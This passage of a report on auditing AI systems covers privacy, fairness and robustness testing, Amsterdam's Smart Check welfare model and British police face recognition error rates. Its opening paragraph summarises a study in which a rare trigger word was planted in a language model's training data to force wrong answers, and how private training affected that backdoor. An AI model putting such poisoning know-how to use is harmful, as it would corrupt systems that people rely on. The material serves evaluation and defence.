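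Private training sometimes helps robustness. Waheed and colleagues planted a rare word in some of a language model's 67,349 training texts and labelled those texts falsely, so that the word would later trigger the wrong answer. With 67 planted texts, the trigger worked 98.9% of the time after ordinary training and 2.0% after private training with an $\varepsilon$ of 1. With 3,367 planted texts, it worked 98.6% of the time despite private training, so testing only one of these amounts would have led to the wrong conclusion about the defence. The formal guarantee does not explain the success against 67 texts, because an $\varepsilon$ of 1 for one record becomes 67 for 67 records together, which is practically no guarantee.

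### Fairness repairs and leakage

Making a model fairer has no consistent effect on privacy. Suleymanov and colleagues tried five methods, such as giving some training records more weight and adjusting the finished model's outputs, on six public datasets and an artificial one. Privacy leakage rose in some combinations of method, model and dataset, and fell in others. One method reduced it most in random forests, which combine many decision trees, but did poorly on single trees and neural networks. Overall accuracy stayed within 1 to 3 points of the original, but the accuracy of individual groups moved by up to 33 points.

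The smallest groups leaked the most, with or without a repair. Under simplifying assumptions, Suleymanov and colleagues show that one record's influence on the model's answer about that person is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n_g}$$

where $n_g$ is the number of people from the group in the training data. One person in a group of 50 therefore leaves a trace about 100 times as large as one person in a group of 5,000.

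Differential privacy does not always solve this at moderate settings. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, white defendants with the favourable outcome were a small group. With an $\varepsilon$ of 5, their leakage stayed above the level of guessing in all five versions of the model, even though accuracy for them fell by up to 49 points. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) describes a variant of private training that made leakage more equal across groups in nearly all of the paper's experiments.

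According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), fairness methods can protect against standard membership inference while making a model more vulnerable to attacks that take a person's group into account. A tester who runs only the standard attack could therefore report that a fairness method had improved privacy when it had made some people easier to identify.

### Legal access to group data

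A tester needs to know people's ethnicity to measure a gap between ethnic groups, and storing that information creates another privacy risk. The GDPR restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not age or gender. The EU AI Act provides a conditional exception for finding and correcting bias, which at first covered only providers of high-risk systems. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to other providers and to deployers (organisations that use a system).

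Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, lists the main conditions. The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, must be inadequate. The organisation also has to limit reuse by technical means, apply state-of-the-art security and delete the data once the bias is corrected.

An assessor can check most of these conditions. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which cites them by their earlier article number, turned them into questions for companies. Do the logs record every access to the sensitive data? Who is responsible for deleting it? Has the company shown, for instance with a statistical analysis, that it could not reliably detect the bias without this data?

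The deletion rule makes repeated testing awkward. If the bank deletes its applicants' ethnicity after correcting a bias, it can't use those records to check whether next year's retrained model has the same bias. The bank would have to collect the data again and justify doing so.

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) used a tool that searches for differences in treatment without demographic labels. This avoids the legal problem with group data, but a cluster of people the algorithm treats badly may not match any group that discrimination law protects.

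### Guesses from names and addresses

American lenders generally may not collect race or ethnicity for loans other than mortgages, so regulators and companies often estimate it. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a surname $s$ with a place of residence $g$ to give the probability that someone belongs to group $r$:

$$P(r\mid s,g)\;\propto\;P(g\mid r)\times P(r\mid s)$$

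The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to". The tester works out this product for every group, then scales the results to add up to 1. Suppose there are only two groups, and 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White. If a neighbourhood is home to 0.05% of all Black people in the country and 0.01% of all White people, someone with that surname who lives there has a 77% chance of being Black. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group, which is false when relatives with the same name live near each other.

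In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) used data on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race to test a version of the method that also uses first names. This version labelled 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters as White. Xin and colleagues report 73.9% accuracy for Black voters, but that figure is the share of people labelled Black who were Black. This version correctly identified only 65% of Black voters.

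Such errors can hide discrimination. Suppose the bank approves 70% of White and 54% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.77. Suppose also that a quarter of the people labelled Black are White and a tenth of those labelled White are Black. These rates are close to the error rates in North Carolina. The tester will then measure approval rates of 68.4% for people labelled White and 58% for those labelled Black, a ratio of 0.85, which is above the usual warning threshold of 0.8.

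Errors in guessing race can also exaggerate a gap, because they depend on where people live. The method tends to label Black people in mostly White areas as White. If prices are higher in mostly Black areas, the group labelled Black will contain too many people who pay the higher prices. Xin and colleagues compared average car insurance premiums and found that Black voters paid \$2.66 a month more than White voters when grouped by stated race, and \$3.42 more when grouped by guessed race. For Asian voters, using guessed race shrank the gap from \$2.04 to \$1.77. These premiums varied only with postcode, age and gender, so location probably mattered more than it would for most loans.

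A tester can count someone as 77% Black and 23% White instead of choosing one label, but this does not remove the bias. According to *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025), this weighting understates the gap between groups when the errors in predicted race are related to the outcome. Assigning each person a single label can overstate or understate the gap, depending on how certain a guess must be before the tester accepts it. The estimated gap in small-business loan approvals can be off by as much as 43%, according to research cited in *STRATA* (2025). A tester with only names and addresses should therefore report a range of possible gaps, or ask a sample of applicants about their ethnicity to see how often the guesses are wrong.

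Even voluntary answers may not be representative. At LinkedIn, only about 6% of American members have stated their race or ethnicity. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company combines these answers with estimates from surnames and locations. One team holds the demographic data and another holds the scores and outcomes. The teams exchange encrypted data, decrypt only the totals, and then delete the individual records. This greatly reduces the privacy risk of the test, but it doesn't correct wrong estimates of members' race.

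### Testing the final version

The bank's tester should measure privacy, robustness and fairness on the version the bank will use, with results for each group, and repeat the tests after every mitigation. If the supplier retrains the loan model to stop a leak, the tester needs to repeat the error and attack tests as well as the leakage test. Waheed and colleagues surveyed 11 software libraries and found none that could measure how a defence against one risk affects the others, so they built Amulet to do this.

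Small groups remain the hardest to test. Confirming that a membership inference attack has a false positive rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 non-members, and a small ethnic group may not have that many. If only 150 are available, a test with no false positives shows only that the rate is below about 2%. The tester should then report that the group's privacy risk is uncertain, even if the model as a whole passes.

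## Amsterdam's welfare model: fairness before and during live use

The city of Amsterdam found bias in Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. It corrected the model and tried the new version on live applications, where bias appeared in the opposite direction. The city disclosed its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, which investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. They published their findings in June 2025. According to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), researchers have independently evaluated comparatively few of the AI systems that public bodies use in employment and welfare.

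### The process and the plan to replace it

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and passes doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. Payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser's figures in *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review story republished by the Pulitzer Center.

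In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first selection. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of them and treat groups more equally. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and hoped to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. Officials also had in mind a recent disaster in which the national government, using an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants.

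### Training data and features

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using their outcomes as labels. It chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature so staff can see what raised a score. The model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit applications and number of registered addresses. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

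The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided obvious stand-ins such as postcode. They knew the remaining features might still correlate with these characteristics.

The labels also had weaknesses. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* says the city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training records carried that label, while caseworkers flagged about 7% of people on benefits.

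### The first bias and four ways to measure it

In a trial without consequences, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged. The city judged fairness by the "false positive share", the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the total number of people in that group. It wanted each group to carry the same burden of needless investigations.

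By this measure, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city then ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they tended to wrongly flag women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals.

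The journalists could not see individual records, because European data protection law prevented the city from sharing them. They sent the city their tests, and officials ran these on the real data and returned totals for eight demographic comparisons. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls this arrangement a first, as far as its reporters know. It depended on trust, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. But it allowed the journalists to compare several fairness measures on the original model:

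| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share flagged among people with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Dutch applicants fared worse on the last measure and non-Dutch applicants on the other three, though by very different margins. The gap is 29% on the city's measure but 70% among people with nothing to investigate. The gaps differ because the city divided by the whole group, including people whom the model was right to flag. Dividing the second row by the third shows that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data counted as investigation-worthy, compared with 47% of the Dutch. A smaller proportion of the non-Dutch group could therefore be wrongly flagged, which lowered its false positive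 share on the city's measure.

One practical advantage of the city's measure is that investigators need to check only the flagged applications. To calculate a false positive rate, they would also need to know how many of the unflagged applicants had done nothing wrong.

### Why the measures conflict

No choice of threshold or training method could have made all four rows equal while the groups differed in their share of true cases. Chouldechova (2017) derived the relation behind this in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*:

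$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot\mathrm{TPR}$$

Here $p$ is the share of true cases in a group, PPV is the share of flags that are correct, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 applicants, with 300 true cases in the first and 100 in the second. In both groups, the model catches 70% of the true cases and 60% of its flags are correct. In the first group, it catches 210 true cases and flags 350 people in total, so it wrongly flags 140 of the 700 people with nothing to investigate, a false positive rate of 20%. In the second group, it catches 70 true cases and flags about 117 people, so it wrongly flags about 47 of 900, or 5%. The city's measure would also differ, at 14% and about 5%.

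If the city required a rate of 5% in both groups and 60% of flags to be correct, the model could catch only about 18% of the true cases in the first group.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. A risk score can't meet three conditions at once unless both groups have equal shares of true cases or the model predicts perfectly: a given score has the same meaning in both groups, true cases have the same average score in both groups, and people who are not true cases also have the same average score in both groups. They also showed that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it comes close to one of those two exceptions.

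Both results depend on the labels being correct. If Amsterdam's caseworkers had wrongly labelled more foreigners than Dutch people as worth investigating, part of the difference between 60% and 47% would come from those errors, and every row of the table would be unreliable.

### Reweighting

To remove the bias against migrants, the city changed how much each training record counted. In the standard version of this method, a record from group $a$ with label $y$ gets the weight

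$$w(a,y)=\frac{P(a)\,P(y)}{P(a,y)}$$

which is the frequency that the combination would have if group and label were unrelated, divided by its actual frequency.

Suppose 240 of 400 non-Western records (60%) and 270 of 600 Western ones (45%) carry the label "investigation-worthy". Each non-Western record with the label then counts as 0.85 of a record, and each one without it counts as 1.23. For Western records, the weights are 1.13 and 0.89. After weighting, 51% of each group has the label, so a feature that only hints at nationality no longer helps the model predict the label. The city's weights moved in the same directions.

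After reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. The model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and reweighting widened that gap. The city told the journalists that it had not looked at parenthood.

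The share of flags that were wrong also became more unequal between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. This was likely because flags on non-Dutch applicants were already correct more often, and dropping the most doubtful of those flags would make them more reliable still. Lighthouse Reports calls the result a mathematical certainty, arguing that reducing one kind of bias always increases another when groups differ in their share of true cases. That overstates the theorem, which rules out perfect equality on every measure but allows a more accurate model to narrow several gaps at once.

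### Reviews and objections

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project before there were any results from live use. The city also assessed the project's effects on data protection and human rights.

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, first heard about the plan in late 2021 and called for the project to stop in March 2022. Openresearch.amsterdam, a city research platform, summarises three objections: that features such as year of birth were discriminatory, that the city was processing too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities, and that there was too little transparency and democratic control. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%, so the city would profile 1,000 people to find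 about 30.

The city responded by dropping age and some other features. This addressed part of the first objection but did not change the proportion of 30 in 1,000. The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, saying that the system was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected particularly to the reweighting. A model could treat migrants fairly as a whole and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. The figures the city later gave the journalists covered one characteristic at a time. If its tests did the same, they could not have ruled out this kind of discrimination.

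Before the pilot, the city published an entry titled *Researchworthiness* (a machine translation) in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. The entry says that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and that it selects applications better than employees do. The entry now lists the model as out of use but still includes both claims.

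### The live pilot

The model processed nearly 1,600 applications during the pilot in the spring and summer of 2023. An employee checked each flagged application before any full investigation, and another employee made the final decision on benefits.

This time the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It was built to reduce the number of investigations but increased it. The share of flagged applications that deserved investigation was almost the same as with caseworkers. More than half of the old investigations had found nothing wrong, so the model's share was probably still below or close to half.

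Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method, false positives fell and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account has stronger support because they published their code and the totals behind it. But neither side could compare the model's selections with caseworkers' choices from the same months because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had completely replaced the old selection method during the pilot.

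"Inconclusive" is a fair description of the evidence on bias. Suppose the 1,600 applicants were half women and half men, and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. Women would be about 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 7% less likely to 62% more likely. Comparing eight pairs of groups also makes chance findings more likely. If the comparisons were independent and there were no real bias, the probability of at least one statistically significant gap at the 5% level would be about a third.

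The city would have needed about 6,400 applications, four times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. The project manager wanted another 12 months for testing and refinement. If the pilot lasted three months, collecting 6,400 applications would have taken roughly that long. Any retraining of the model during that time would have meant starting the count again.

### Why the earlier pass did not carry over

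Chance may explain part of the reversal. The design of the earlier tests probably explains some of it as well.

One problem was selective labels, meaning that the city knew the outcome only for people it had chosen to investigate. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 applicants have one registered address and 1,000 have several, with 100 true cases in each group. Caseworkers investigate people with one address only when their other papers look wrong, so they investigate 100 and find 60 true cases. They distrust frequent movers, so they investigate 300 people with several addresses and find 90. In the training data, the rate is therefore 60% for people with one address and 30% for those with several. A model would learn to treat frequent moves as a sign of lower risk, although the true rate is 10% in both groups. Real selection could distort the data in either direction, and nobody can tell which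 from the investigated cases alone.

Selective labels may also have made the reweighted model look better than it was. Lighthouse Reports says experts reinvestigated the applications the model had flagged in the first trial. Reweighting changed which applicants the model flagged. If the experts had checked only the original model's choices, the city had no new evidence about applicants whom only the reweighted model would flag, and some of these may have been the women and Dutch applicants it wrongly flagged in the pilot.

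A random sample would help, as it would for the lender that never learns about refused applicants. According to its entry in the Algorithm Register, another Dutch public body adds randomly chosen cases to those its algorithm selects and doesn't tell staff which are which. The drawback is that some people face checks without any grounds for suspicion.

The high share of true cases in the training data also distorted the scores. If half of the training records were true cases but only 7% of real applicants are, and nothing else differs, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a real probability of about 9%:

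$$\frac{0.56}{0.44}\times\frac{0.07}{0.93}\approx 0.096,\qquad \frac{0.096}{1.096}\approx 0.09$$

This fits with the excess of flags in the pilot. Lighthouse Reports considers the excess easy to fix by raising the threshold, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

The applicants may have changed too. The first trial used applications from a period that included coronavirus lockdowns, and the pilot came more than a year after it ended. People who lose their jobs in a lockdown may have different savings and benefit histories from those who apply in an ordinary summer. The reviewers of flagged applications may also have changed, and because the label is so subjective, a stricter or more lenient reviewer could shift the results even if the model stayed the same.

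### The decision to stop

In early November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to end the project because the model risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. City councillors agreed the following April. The city estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

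The testing arguably worked, because the city measured the model in use, found it neither clearly fair nor clearly useful, and withdrew it after 1,600 applications. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested its own welfare model for disproportionate flagging.

But no system could have passed the standard that the model failed. A sample can show that a gap is probably smaller than some limit, but it can't show that the gap is zero, and Amsterdam had not agreed on a limit. In October 2023, before the decision, the city's audit office urged the executive to discuss with the city council how certain they should be that an algorithm is free of bias. The executive agreed, in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), and planned the discussion for the first half of 2024, which was too late for Smart Check.

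The caseworkers who resumed the selection would not have passed the fairness test either. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping the pilot also meant returning to a process with its own biases. The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times.

The Participation Council and de Zwart thought all of this missed the point. De Zwart doubted that a government may legitimately use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, and error rates do not address that doubt. The law leaves room for such objections. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, because its legislation did not strike a fair balance between fraud detection and privacy, as *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) recounts. A good fairness score also does not settle whether a system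 discriminates in law. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie TUe* (2026), a Dutch research report, finds that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far fairness measures overlap with the legal concept of discrimination.

The pilot could have answered part of the council's case, because whether profiling 1,000 people is proportionate depends partly on how many needless investigations it prevents. Halving them would have weakened the objection, but the pilot increased investigations, which strengthened the council's argument about proportionality. It did not address whether the city should profile applicants at all. The council had raised that question in March 2022, about a year before the pilot, and the city could have decided it then without test data. De Zwart suggested using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

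## Face recognition: laboratory error rates and police use

British police forces buy their face recognition software, whereas Amsterdam built the model it tested. The forces rely on outside laboratories to measure how often the software makes mistakes, and on whose faces. Police have since used some of the same products on the streets and in investigations, so the laboratory figures can be compared with what happened there.

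### NIST's tests on sealed images

NIST, the US standards institute, runs the best-known tests. Developers submit their software free of charge, and NIST tests it on photographs they never see and publishes the results under each developer's name. In the talk *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) stresses that this is not certification.

The software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and gives any two photographs a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold $T$, which the system's owner chooses, the system treats the photographs as showing one person. A false match occurs when two different people score at or above the threshold, and a false non-match when two photographs of the same person score below it:

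$$\mathrm{FMR}=P(\text{score}\ge T\mid\text{different people}),\qquad \mathrm{FNMR}=P(\text{score}<T\mid\text{same person})$$

Raising the threshold reduces false matches and increases false non-matches, so neither rate means much without the other.

The images are kept secret so developers can't tune their software to them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the labels, some of which are wrong. Grother attributes some apparent false matches among police mugshots to records that list one person under two identities, and others to twins and siblings.

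On good photographs, the best software now makes very few mistakes. Grother added his own 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people, and leading algorithms matched later pictures of him to it, even when they were taken in shadow or in full profile. The remaining failures come mainly from very poor images, many years of ageing, childhood and injury. Very small images also cause false matches. Two strangers can get a high similarity score when one picture is only 32 by 24 pixels.

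### Differences between groups

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) found that error rates varied by sex, age, and race or country of birth. False match rates could differ between groups by a factor of ten or even a hundred.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the web page of its continuing evaluation, explains that the two kinds of error have different causes. False non-matches come largely from poor photography, such as underexposed dark skin or a camera at the wrong height. False matches occur even in perfect photographs, when an algorithm gives generally higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one group. This can happen if the training data contained too few people from that group.

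To measure false matches, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000. It then compares portraits of strangers of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Grother's slides from June 2026 show one algorithm's results for men aged 20 to 35. The false match rate was about 1 in 24,000 for two men born in Poland and 1 in 1,550 for two men born in Ghana, some 15 times higher. For a pair with one man from each country, it was about 1 in a million or lower. Pairing strangers at random would therefore include many pairs that are easy to tell apart and underestimate the risk to people who resemble each other.

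### From one comparison to a crowd

Live face recognition compares every passer-by with every face on a watchlist. If the comparisons are independent and the list has $N$ faces, the chance of a false alert for one passer-by is

$$1-(1-\mathrm{FMR})^N\approx N\times\mathrm{FMR}$$

where the approximation holds while the result is small.

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera, none of them on a watchlist of 5,000, and the false match rate is one in a million comparisons. The system makes 500 million comparisons, so the police should expect 500 false alerts. Now suppose the rate is five times as high for a tenth of the crowd. The other 90,000 people still produce 450 false alerts, but these 10,000 produce 250, more than a third of the new total of 700.

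If 50 people on the list also walk past and the system recognises 45 of them, only about 6% of alerts are correct. Police systems therefore need a far lower false match rate than one in a million. A stricter threshold that cut every group's rate a hundredfold would leave seven false alerts, still divided unequally among the groups.

NIST warns that this arithmetic does not apply to every product, because some search algorithms do more than compare faces one by one. Those algorithms need to be tested separately.

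### The National Physical Laboratory's street tests

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports a test of the NEC software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) recruited 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets to walk past police cameras in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022, about ten times each. The laboratory later replayed the video and used the software to compare the faces in it with photographs of the recruits and 178,000 police custody images, which showed equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women.

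At NEC's default threshold of 0.6, the software recognised people on the watchlist 89% of the time. With 10,000 people on the list, it raised a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000. At thresholds of 0.58 and below, it raised false alerts for significantly more Black participants than Asian or White ones, so Mansfield recommended 0.6 or above.

NPL ran the same videos through a competing product for the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). These are the results with a watchlist of 180,000:

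| Threshold | Listed people recognised | Number of false alerts | False alert rate, Black women | False alert rate, White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 5.02% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 2.67% | 0% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 0.83% | 0% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 0.33% | 0% |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

NPL considers the software equitable at a threshold of 55 because the differences between groups are not statistically significant. But all seven false alerts came from three people, so the test had little chance of finding a significant difference. One of the 60 Black women had false alerts, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 0.1% to about 9%. Black women had the highest false alert rate at every threshold in the table that produced any, so the difference probably persists at 55.

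The false alert rate for Black women may still matter little in practice. It falls in proportion to the size of the watchlist, so with 1,800 faces it would be about 1 in 12,000, well below the maximum of 1 in 1,000 that British police guidance suggests.

### Corsight's software in Essex

Essex Police uses Corsight's software at a threshold of 55. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* recounts that the force had promised "0.6 or above" in an earlier assessment, a figure taken from tests of NEC's software. Each algorithm has its own scale of scores, so a force cannot use the threshold for one to set the threshold for another.

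Cambridge University tested the system in Essex in February 2025 with 188 actors. At a threshold of 55, it recognised 50.7% of the actors on the watchlist, compared with 89% in NPL's test. NPL filmed on sunny days and used watchlist photographs taken the same day, whereas police photographs may be years old. That could explain part of the gap, though the tests also used different cameras and people.

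Essex Police's *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) reports that the Cambridge researchers also found that the system correctly recognised Black participants more often than White participants, by about ten in every 100. Even though these alerts are correct, the difference means that if the police seek equal numbers of Black and White people for similar offences, they will catch more of the Black people.

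Jennings reports four false alerts from 2,586,230 faces scanned. At NPL's rate, and with Essex's average watchlist of about 2,000, there would have been around 50 false alerts. NPL's estimate is based on three people, so it could be far off, and the crowds were different. Essex may also count only false alerts that led officers to approach someone, which is how Jennings describes the first false alert.

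The four cases show a weakness with poor watchlist photographs that NPL could not have found by testing with clean ones. Two involved tiny image files on the watchlist, the kind of input Grother warns about. In another, the system matched a side-on photograph of a missing child to a stranger with a score of 75.46, although NPL had seen no false alert above 61. Essex has since raised the minimum size for faces in watchlist photographs.

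The force suspended the system in August 2025, after three of these false alerts in nine days, while it studied the Cambridge results. Before resuming, it asked the Police Chief Scientific Adviser about lowering the threshold to 51. He answered that recognising 1.7% more people was not necessarily worth 0.23% more false alerts. The 0.23% figure fits only NPL's results for a watchlist of 180,000. With a watchlist of 2,000, the lower threshold would add about one false alert per 39,000 people, which makes it look considerably more attractive.

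Essex Police resumed live facial recognition in April 2026 and kept the threshold at 55. The force says in *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) that its supplier has changed the technology to reduce the disparity. If the force now uses the changed version, neither study tested its current software.

### The Police National Database

Police also search for faces after a crime. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody images in the Police National Database. The software returns a list of candidates, which a trained operator and then an investigator must check.

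The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the database's software, made by Cognitec, on a gallery of about 180,000 images. In 3,513 searches, the person was in the gallery, and with no threshold the software ranked the right person first in all but three. In another 3,914 searches, the person was not there, so any candidate above the threshold was a false positive:

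| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | White people | Asian people | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

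At a match threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black women was almost 100 times the 0.1% rate for White women. At 0.70 it was only about five times as high, but the gap grew from 10 percentage points to 57. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the search found 87% of the Black people in the gallery, compared with 91% of White and 98% of Asian people.

A false positive can harm someone in the database who resembles the suspect. NPL estimated the race and sex of these people, assuming that police search for the same mix of people as they arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the wrong top candidates, though they account for 1% of arrests. White men would make up 29%, compared with 69% of arrests.

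Police searches are harder than the ones in NPL's test. The national database is about 100 times larger than the test gallery, and every additional face is another chance of a false match. NPL also used sharp photographs, while police often have a still from a security or doorbell camera. The table is therefore better evidence of differences between groups than of error rates in police searches.

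The Home Office says in its summary that the software favours some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It also says that at the police's setting the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In NPL's results, the software reaches 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) refused to tell journalists which threshold was in use.

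Police chiefs had known of the bias for more than a year by then. According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, they learned of it in September 2024, and the NPCC raised the threshold for a potential match. This cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. The NPCC reversed the decision a month later because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

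That fall is much larger than NPL's test would predict for correct matches, since raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8% of them. Either most of the lost leads pointed to the wrong people, in which case the forces lost little, or poor photographs of the right people score far lower than NPL's sharp ones, in which case the forces lost real suspects. To find out, the NPCC would have needed to count how many of the lost leads were correct.

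The Home Office published NPL's report in December 2025. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had heard of the bias only the week before, which it called "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The police reissued their training and guidance for operators. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate and bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. NPL tested the Idemia software and found settings at which it searched accurately without significant differences between groups, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). Trials were due to begin in early 2026.

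### Tests for vendors and buyers

BSI, the British standards body, sells a testing service to AI companies. Successful clients receive a letter that BSI describes as "affirming your claimed performance metrics". In it, BSI confirms only that the client reported its figures correctly, so a client that accurately reported a tenfold difference between groups could receive one.

In May 2025 Corsight became the first face recognition company to complete BSI's AI testing. BSI's announcement, *Corsight AI is first biometric organization to undergo AI testing service* (2025), lists four standards behind the service: ISO 24027 on bias, ISO 24029-1 on the robustness of neural networks, ISO 4213 on measuring classification performance and ISO 3532-2 on medical images for 3D printing. Since the list includes medical imaging, it probably describes the whole service rather than BSI's work for Corsight.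 The announcement gives no error rates, thresholds, sample sizes or results by group.

Biometric Update's *Corsight first to complete BSI’s AI facial recognition trustworthiness evaluation* concluded that the software complied with standards for guarding against bias, but that does not follow from a check of the vendor's own figures. Essex Police lists the BSI test as evidence in its equality assessment. NPL's report on the same vendor shows that seven alerts came from three people, so readers can judge its conclusion for themselves. BSI's announcement gives readers nothing to check.

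Public test results can mislead a buyer too. Corsight supplied Essex with NIST results from 2022, in which false match rates ranged from 1 in 2,000 for White women to 1 in 909 for Black women. Jennings subtracts one rate from the other and presents the difference, 0.0006, as a sign of even performance, although the rate for Black women was more than twice the rate for White women. A bigger problem is that no force could use the threshold in these tests, because at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, a watchlist of 2,000 would trigger false alerts for about 86% of passers-by. The results don't show how the groups compare at a stricter threshold.

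Resaro, a company that tests AI systems, describes an evaluation designed around a buyer's needs. It compared several vendors' products on small devices that process images themselves, whereas NIST assumes powerful servers in its tests. Resaro notes that some vendors do not sell the algorithms they submit to NIST. It built test images to resemble the buyer's conditions, measured speed, compared results by gender and skin colour, and tried to fool the systems with presentation attacks, such as holding up a photograph of someone else.

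This should help the buyer more than a general ranking. Resaro acknowledges that the test covers only the agreed conditions and that a major upgrade may require a new test. It published its method without the vendors' names or error rates, so other buyers can copy the method but not use the findings.

### Alerts, watchlists and the law

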